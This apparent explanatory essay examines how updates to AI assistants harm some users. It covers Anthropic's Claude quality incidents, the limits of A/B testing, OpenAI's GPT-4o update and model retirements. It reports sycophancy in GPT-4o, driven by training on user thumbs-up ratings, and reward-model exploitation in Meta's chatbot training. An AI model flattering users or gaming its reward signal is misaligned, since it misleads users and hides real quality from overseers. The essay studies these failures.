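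From 5 August, the company's routing system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming option to read a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and the users who sent them got worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread load across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

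The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups, so a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. At Amazon the misrouted share peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and at Google it stayed below 0.0004 per cent.

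The 30 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish how many bad answers each affected user received. If the fault had hit 0.8 per cent of requests at random, someone who sent 500 requests would have had a 98 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. Among regular users of Sonnet 4, a figure as low as 30 per cent would suggest that the fault hit the same people repeatedly. But the figure doesn't prove this, because many Claude Code users may have sent few requests or used other models.

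On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a second problem, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and programmers got obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

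New code for choosing the next token exposed the remaining fault the same week. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden these errors until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

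This token-selection fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. A support worker who pasted a customer's failed prompt into a fresh session might well have got a good answer and closed the complaint.

### Why the 2025 checks missed it

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late in the month. By then developers were sharing examples widely on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and some suspected that the company was throttling quality.

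Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small group. The company said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which it attributes partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. That makes sense for a test that checks only the finished work, because the test passes if the model writes a broken line of code and then repairs it. But the user has seen the mistake and paid for the extra steps.

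The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The dilution table suggests how little those evaluations could have detected early on. If misrouting had cut the success rate on affected requests by 30 percentage points, detecting it at 0.8 per cent of traffic would have taken about 440,000 runs per version, compared with about 1,200 in the worst hour. These figures are only illustrations, because Anthropic never said how much worse the misrouted answers were.

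Privacy rules slowed the search. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so staff often couldn't look at the exchanges that had gone wrong. The faults also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

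Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where errors such as misrouting can occur.

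The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, did not think more evaluations were the answer and pointed to an apparent absence of unit tests, small automatic checks of single components. A unit test could have caught the token-selection fault by checking that the most probable token survives the selection step. Such a test passes or fails without depending on an average, but it would have had to run with the batch sizes that triggered the fault, and it would not have caught the misrouting.

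### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later complaints about Claude Code rose again. This time the company could quickly rule out its servers, because the causes were in the harness. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Who was exposed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Less intelligent work |
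| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models, in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The dates explain much of the confusion. A programmer who kept the default effort setting and often resumed old sessions would have seen the tool get worse in early March and again in late March, recover by 10 April, and decline again on 16 April. Another who had set the effort to high and always started new sessions would have seen nothing wrong until the length limits took effect.

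**The default effort.** *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the effort setting affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, and how many steps it takes before it reports back. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default.

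Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the new setting while it was still in force, calling it a "sweet spot" for most users. He may well have been right, but extra work from the model is probably most valuable on hard problems, and some users work on little else. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a post by a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any more.

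Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog inside the product and later added notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. In the discussion under Cherny's post, one user reported learning of the new default only after their results had become much worse and they had lost perhaps a day's work. On 7 April the company restored high effort.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long pause, a conversation drops out of the cache and the server has to process all of it again. Anthropic therefore decided that when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, it would delete the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything.

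A bug made the deletion happen on every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The repeated deletions also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

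Whether users encountered this fault depended on how they worked. Someone who kept one session open all day and took a long lunch would have had the fault all afternoon, every day, for two weeks. An evaluation that runs each task without a pause would never have triggered it.

Because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, engineers added an instruction to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. They tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it with the new model on 16 April.

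During the investigation, they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Averaging easily dilutes a loss like that. If a vendor averages ten evaluations and one falls by three points, the average falls by 0.3 points.

A drop in one evaluation out of many can also be a fluke. If someone runs twenty independent evaluations after a change that had no effect, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant decline. A fluke is less likely here because both models declined. Still, Anthropic didn't publish how many evaluations it ran or how many questions were in the one where scores fell. Withdrawing the instruction was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the instruction caused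 the decline.

### Why staff did not see the 2026 faults

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code heavily, but many were using a build for testing new features instead of the customers' build. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug in resumed sessions. One involved how the server queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the customers' build.

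The code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. After the engineers started looking for the cause, they needed more than a week to find and confirm it. They later had Claude review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

In response, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, test the effect of each line, and restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. Its code reviewer would get access to more repositories, and changes that might reduce intelligence would go through a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April.

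These measures would work better against the length limits than against the bug in resumed sessions. More evaluations might have caught the 3 per cent drop before release. But a broad suite of uninterrupted tasks won't trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause, and in a gradual release its effect will be lost in the average unless someone looks at resumed sessions separately.

### How far Anthropic's account goes

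The company was right that the API was unaffected in 2026. Programs that call the API directly set their own effort level, keep their own history and supply their own system prompt, so none of the three changes reached them. Anyone who checked the complaints through the API would have found nothing. "API" here excludes the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, which the changes did affect.

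Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Nothing in the record contradicts this as far as the weights are concerned. But the company deliberately lowered the default effort after its own tests showed that doing so slightly reduced intelligence. It expected users to prefer the tradeoff and later admitted that it had made the wrong choice.

Anthropic's earlier replies described one cause accurately but did not mention another. When Axios asked about the complaints, the company said it had adjusted the default effort, denied any connection with a shortage of computing power, and pointed to a 6 March post by Cherny about how to change the setting. By the time Axios published this on 16 April, Anthropic had already restored the old default and fixed the bug in resumed sessions. It released the length limits the same day.

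Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's response that demand had stretched its infrastructure but the faults had specific technical causes. These explanations can both be true, as Anthropic's own account mentions cost as well as speed. Medium effort made users' limits last longer, and deleting old reasoning was meant to make resumed sessions cheaper. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because the only evidence about motives comes from the company.

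For the 2026 faults, Anthropic did not publish how many people resumed sessions while the bug was live, how many turns it spoiled or how far scores fell at medium effort. For the 2025 faults, it published request shares and the 30 per cent figure, though its interim notice of 9 September had given no numbers. Without fuller figures, nobody outside the company can check whether the listed faults were large enough to explain the volume of complaints.

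Independent measurements do little to fill the gap. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan doesn't report the number of tasks or how the team combined these measures. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign of the damage, but the results barely differed between models: Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. A comparison between models also can't isolate faults in the harness.

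Some users doubted that the repairs were complete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after the announced reversal. The article treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence. The phrases the user objected to, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits that Anthropic withdrew, and one person's impression of better output needs a controlled test.

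Anthropic's list may omit another cause. While Cherny was answering a user's analysis of thousands of session logs, another user sent him five transcripts of bad sessions. All of them had run at high effort, so the lower default could not explain them. Cherny found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. He suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and still got similar bad results.

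## What A/B tests and user ratings leave out

Anthropic's test suites missed faults that appeared only in resumed sessions or on certain servers. An A/B test can cover those conditions because it runs on real users doing their usual work. Assignment is random, so any difference in outcomes comes from either the update or chance. But an A/B test estimates an average effect, and the vendor can't determine from it how many users the update harmed, however much data it collects.

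### How many users lost

Suppose a vendor checks whether the assistant completes each user's main task in a given week. In the A/B test, 80 per cent of users succeed with the old version and 82 per cent with the new one. Every user has two possible outcomes, one with each version, and the vendor sees only one of them. If it could see both, it could sort users into four types:

| | Would succeed with the new version | Would fail with the new version |
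|---|---|---|
| Would succeed with the old version | *b* | *h* |
| Would fail with the old version | *g* | *f* |

The share harmed is *h*. The old version's success rate gives *b* + *h* = 80 per cent, and the new version's gives *b* + *g* = 82 per cent. The new version fails 18 per cent of users (*h* + *f*), so *h* can't exceed 18 per cent. It can also be zero, if the update helped 2 per cent of users and hurt nobody. In general,

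max(0, *p*<sub>old</sub> − *p*<sub>new</sub>) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*<sub>old</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>)

where *p* is the success rate. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that the two rates allow no tighter limits, even with unlimited data. If the success rate is 80 per cent in both groups, the share harmed can be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, and Kallus argues that nobody should call a change harmless merely because its average effect is zero.

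The flip table for 10,000 tasks had the same limits, 0 to 1,800 broken tasks, but the tester could fill in its cells because both versions attempted every task. Users can't repeat the same week with the other version. A vendor could switch people between versions halfway through, but their work changes from week to week. Side-by-side comparisons do show one person two answers to the same request, but they record which answer she prefers at that moment, which may have little to do with whether her invoices are correct.

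The upper limit is a worst case, because two versions of a product usually fail many of the same people. Part of *h* may also be random variation, as with flips between single runs.

Vendors can narrow the range if they know something about their users before the test. Suppose a fifth of users mainly make charts, which the old version did badly, and their success rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while everyone else's falls from 95 to 90 per cent. The overall rates are still 80 and 82 per cent. The update harmed between 0 and 20 per cent of the chart makers and between 5 and 10 per cent of the others. Weighted by group size, that is between 4 and 12 per cent of all users, even though the average rose.

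### Chatbot experiments that looked below the average

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, ran an A/B test on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. For 18 days, they randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a chatbot with either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one, using the same model for both. The warm persona raised the average number of exchanges per user by 24.2 per cent and the number of files the chatbot produced, such as images and reports, by 12.3 per cent.

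They then grouped users by their opening message, which people wrote before seeing either persona. In the first session, the persona made no significant difference to people who came to get a task done. People who came to socialise had 16.0 per cent more exchanges but did not get significantly more files. People who came to explore a topic had 15.9 per cent more exchanges and got 18.7 per cent more files. A vendor that tracked only the number of exchanges would have thought the persona had the same effect on these last two groups.

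None of the groups clearly lost from the warm persona, but the experiment measured use and output, not whether anyone was better off. It also included only new users, so it doesn't show how someone used to the neutral persona would take the change. Effects often differ between users, but that doesn't always mean that some group lost. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which an AI assistant helped human agents identify customers' problems faster in all five groups ranked by earlier performance, by between 3.9 and 10.9 per cent.

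### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI trained updates to it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh information. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

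*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision to launch the update from interviews with OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those, one called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off.

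The numbers were good, and OpenAI launched the update despite the unease of a few experts. It rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

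Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the warning was more specific than a vague feeling.

One of two failures was that OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. A vendor can fix this by adding the test, as OpenAI then did.

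The metrics OpenAI did have also went up because the model flattered people. Ratings and daily returns improve when people enjoy flattery, so a larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help judge it, so the test was not an independent check on that part of the training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return, but they were less willing to repair the conflict.

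Search engines had the same problem much earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people had to search again and clicked on advertisements instead.

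OpenAI never published the A/B figures, so outsiders can't tell whether most users disliked HH or a vocal minority did. The researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wondered whether the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes but useless for personal reflection and debate. The effect may also have depended on each user's history, because OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Lambert points out that a vendor testing for that would need a set of artificial users covering the whole range of normal use, which is close to impossible.

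The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. But if an update did harm a few dozen people this way, an average over hundreds of millions of users would not show it.

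OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as sycophancy and hallucination, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighting long-term satisfaction is harder than adding a test for sycophancy, because the vendor has to wait for the results.

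### Short tests and novelty

A/B tests often last only days or weeks, according to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), and their results can differ a lot from an update's lasting effect. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied this problem at Google. Showing more ads raised revenue at first, but over months people learned to look at and click on ads less. After measuring this, Google halved the advertising on mobile devices, according to a blog post on their work, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022).

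Early results can also make a new version look better than it is simply because it is new, which researchers call the novelty effect. The opposite is the primacy effect, where early results understate the benefit because people used to the old version need time to adjust. According to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), if the measured effect is still rising or falling when a test ends, the vendor can't determine the long-term effect from the data.

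In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked a novelty effect in chatbots over four weeks. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the variants every weekday. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the friendly variants had fallen a little and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about as much.

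Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it increased faster among people using the friendly variants. They did not find those variants significantly more helpful, and four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. A test that stopped on the first day would have shown an engagement advantage nearly three times as large as the one that lasted, and would have missed the growing attachment. It would still have correctly shown that the friendly variants were more engaging.

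Vendors can look for novelty effects by plotting the difference between the groups day by day, or by comparing people who have just started using the new version with people who have used it many times. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) applied an automatic check for such trends and flagged many experiments, usually to the surprise of the people running them. The check can raise false alarms, because an experiment that starts on a weekend can show a similar trend.

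### People who leave and people who never rate

A short test also over-represents frequent users. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of opening the product on any given day has a 52 per cent chance of appearing in a seven-day test, while a daily user is certain to appear. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) works out the resulting error when an update affects light and heavy users differently. If an update helps daily users and confuses occasional ones, the test will make it look better than it is.

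Users who give up on a product stop producing data. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) uses a theoretical model to show how departures can bias live tests when users differ. Some metrics improve when people leave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of engagement that Meta uses to test its social chatbots. One, "depth", is the average activity among users who were active at all. Suppose 900 users send 20 messages a week and 100 send 5, for an average of 18.5. If an update drives away the 100 and changes nothing for the rest, depth rises to 20, a gain of 8 per cent. The other measure, "breadth", counts everyone in the group and would fall, so a vendor that looks at both would see the loss.

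A longer study can detect slower effects, but more participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 answered. The researchers corrected for the possibility that the people who stayed were unusual, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.

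Most users who stay never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6 per cent), in about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of them never rated an answer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for frustration in what developers typed next, and found negative sentiment in about 7 per cent of turns. Developers who later stopped using the assistant had tended to be more negative, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

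*UXBench* (2026) found a similar gap in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times but repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. People sometimes repeat a request just to get another version, not to complain. But when the bookkeeper gets the wrong column order and asks again, a vendor that counts messages records more engagement, much as Bing did.

The ratings users do give are skewed towards certain kinds of answer. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and rarely give one to a clarifying question. When they trained a model to predict thumbs-up ratings, it scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. An assistant that asked the bookkeeper to confirm the column order before starting might therefore get a lower score, even if the question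 saved the bookkeeper an hour.

### What a randomised test can rule out

A/B tests are still good evidence of whether a metric has changed on average. Suppose each group has 100,000 users and both succeed 80 per cent of the time. The margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 0.35 percentage points. If people on the bookkeeper's forum believe that the assistant has got worse for nearly everyone, this result is a very good reason to think they are wrong, provided that the metric tracks what they mean by "worse".

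A comparison group lets an A/B test separate a model's effects from those of outside events. In a four-week study of chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became less lonely but also socialised less with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. In an A/B test, a holiday affects both groups and cancels out. A fault in servers that both groups share also cancels out, so an A/B test of a new model would not have revealed the misrouting at Anthropic if it had hit both versions equally.

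The GPT-4o episode also makes expert impressions look more reliable than they probably are. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers, who were right in this case. But nobody publishes a list of the launches that felt slightly off to someone and went well, so we don't know how often such warnings are false alarms. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and presumably the people who proposed the rest had believed in them.

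An A/B test can also expose a fault that other metrics hide. Before Meta deployed the twelfth version of its social chatbot model, a reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, which was unusually high. In a seven-day A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat preference rates above 65 per cent as a warning.

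When testers and metrics disagree, a vendor can ask the testers what bothers them and measure that, rather than choosing between them on instinct. If HH felt too eager to praise, OpenAI could have given both versions a few hundred bad business plans and counted how often each version called a plan promising. That would have taken much less time than the rollback and the investigation that followed.

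## Why long-term users can lose when the model improves

Long-term users can lose from an update in ways that newcomers can't, because they have built habits, prompts or attachments around an earlier version. Testers can compare two versions' answers directly, but the value of an answer also depends on what the user does with it. Suppose a bookkeeper has learned over a year that her assistant often misreads handwritten dates but almost never gets a total wrong, so she checks only the dates. An update then fixes the dates but introduces a few wrong totals. The assistant now makes fewer errors, but more of them end up in her books because she still doesn't check the totals.

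### When the errors move

Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user if, for every input *x*,

*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*<sub>old</sub>(*x*)) together imply *A*(*x*, *h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*))

Here *m*(*x*) means that the user trusts the AI with input *x*, and *A*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) means that version *h* recommends the right action. The new version must therefore keep every right answer that the user relied on, but it can make new errors on tasks that she checks anyway. An update that gets some previously correct totals wrong fails this condition for the bookkeeper but can meet it for a colleague who checks every total. The compatibility score counts all of the old version's right answers, whether or not the user relied on them.

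In a game that tested this idea, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A player who accepted Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing "compute" instead always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Objects were defective at random, so players could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

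Each game had 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time until an update halfway through raised this to 85 per cent. For some players, the update only narrowed the pattern of errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to judge correctly. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the new pattern. Their scores later levelled off again.

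To show how large the effect can be, the table gives expected earnings per 100 objects for a newcomer who accepts every verdict and for an experienced player who knows exactly where the old Marvin erred.

| | Newcomer | Experienced player with old habits | Experienced player after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | $0.00 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| After an update with no new errors | $1.00 | $3.20 | $3.40 |
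| After an update that moves every error | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.40 |

If the experienced player keeps her old habits, she gains nothing from the fixes, because she still presses "compute" on the objects the old model got wrong. If all the new model's errors fall on objects the old model got right, she accepts 65 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones and loses almost all her earnings. Average earnings across all players still rise from 32 to 92 cents if nine in ten are newcomers.

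These results depend on the payoffs. A mistake cost four times what a right answer earned, and even a player who relearned perfectly could gain only 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, so accepting one wrong recommendation would erase the gain. The effect would be smaller in work where errors do less harm. But players learned the outcome after every round, while the bookkeeper might not discover a wrong total until the end of the tax year, so she would probably take much longer to adapt.

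In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used the same game to study how people learn where an AI fails. They hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the worst-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which probably made learning look somewhat easier than it is. One player worked with a version of Marvin that always erred on small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and worked out the full rule only after about 45 rounds.

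Players learned more slowly when the rule was complicated or the objects had more features. They also learned less when Marvin's errors followed the rule less closely. When Marvin erred on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and on none of the others, players improved with practice. When it also erred on 15 per cent of the others, players barely improved, and only about half of them chose the best action.

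Neither experiment used a language model. Chatbots sometimes fail at easy requests and succeed at hard ones, much like the condition in which players learned very little. People who never learned where a chatbot fails can't lose that knowledge when it is updated. An update that moves errors should therefore hurt users most where the old errors were regular enough to learn, like the misread dates.

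### Prompts that fitted the old version

Long-term users also adapt their instructions. The bookkeeper may have spent weeks finding the wording that makes her assistant keep the columns in order. Write *s*(*v*, *p*) for the quality of her results when version *v* gets prompt *p*. Let *p*<sub>old</sub> be the prompt she tuned to the old version and *p*<sub>new</sub> the best one she can find for the new version. The change she experiences if she keeps her prompt is

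*s*(new, *p*<sub>old</sub>) − *s*(old, *p*<sub>old</sub>) = [*s*(new, *p*<sub>new</sub>) − *s*(old, *p*<sub>old</sub>)] − [*s*(new, *p*<sub>new</sub>) − *s*(new, *p*<sub>old</sub>)]

An update's effect on a long-term user has two parts: the lasting change once she has adapted, and the loss she can recover by rewriting her prompt. Suppose the model processed 90 per cent of her invoices correctly before the update, and processes 75 per cent correctly afterwards with the same prompt, but would reach 93 per cent with a new one. She has lost 15 points, but rewriting the prompt would recover 18 and leave her 3 points better off than before. A vendor that tests each version with a prompt written for it would see only the 3-point gain. To separate the two parts, a tester has to run the old prompt on both versions and then put real effort into improving it for the new one.

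People complained about this kind of loss when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

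The posts are good evidence that some people had built their work around GPT-4o. They can't show how many prompts stopped working or how much rewriting those prompts would have helped, because nobody ran the same prompts on both models.

OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as generating creative ideas to newer models. OpenAI also offers organisations temporary access to some older models while they adapt their workflows and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up with their own instructions), as described in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

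### Replika's change in 2023

Replika is an app in which people talk to an artificial companion, and some users treated theirs as a romantic partner. In February 2023, the company removed erotic role play without announcing it first. It had recently faced a ban from Italy's data protection authority, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*

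*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used the company's deliberate removal of a feature that users valued as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can study much as if they had. It found that such a change could make users feel that their companion had become someone else, leading to mourning and worse mental health, even though the companion was still available. The study is a weak guide to updates that only shift a chatbot's tone, because this one took away something users valued.

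In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same reaction across many products. They listed 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of these, they collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for wider trends.

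Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes, and grief-related language became more emotionally intense. Reactions were stronger on several measures when people lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or a form of intimacy.

We can't tell from this how often updates cause distress. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access completely or users had publicly reacted badly to it. Distressed members may also have posted more than usual, which would raise a forum's average even if nobody's mood had changed.

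The software that labelled the posts was about 90 per cent accurate in earlier tests, which adds further uncertainty. If one post in a hundred really expressed suicidal thoughts and the software mislabelled a tenth of all posts, more than nine in ten flagged posts would be false alarms. A sudden rise in flagged posts still suggests that the language in these forums changed, but we can't calculate from it how many people are at risk.

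### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 6–7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who accused the company of a "bait-and-switch" in a post with 10,000 upvotes. That Sunday, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

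About 27 per cent of the posts Lai analysed expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, twice the share that described practical dependence. Some users had named their chatbot and felt it could not survive on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Other samples give very different shares. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found emotional dependence or attachment in 38 per cent of 76 English posts and 78 per cent of 74 Japanese ones. These are shares of posts, not users, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. People who missed GPT-4o badly were also far more likely to use the hashtag than people who hardly noticed it was gone.

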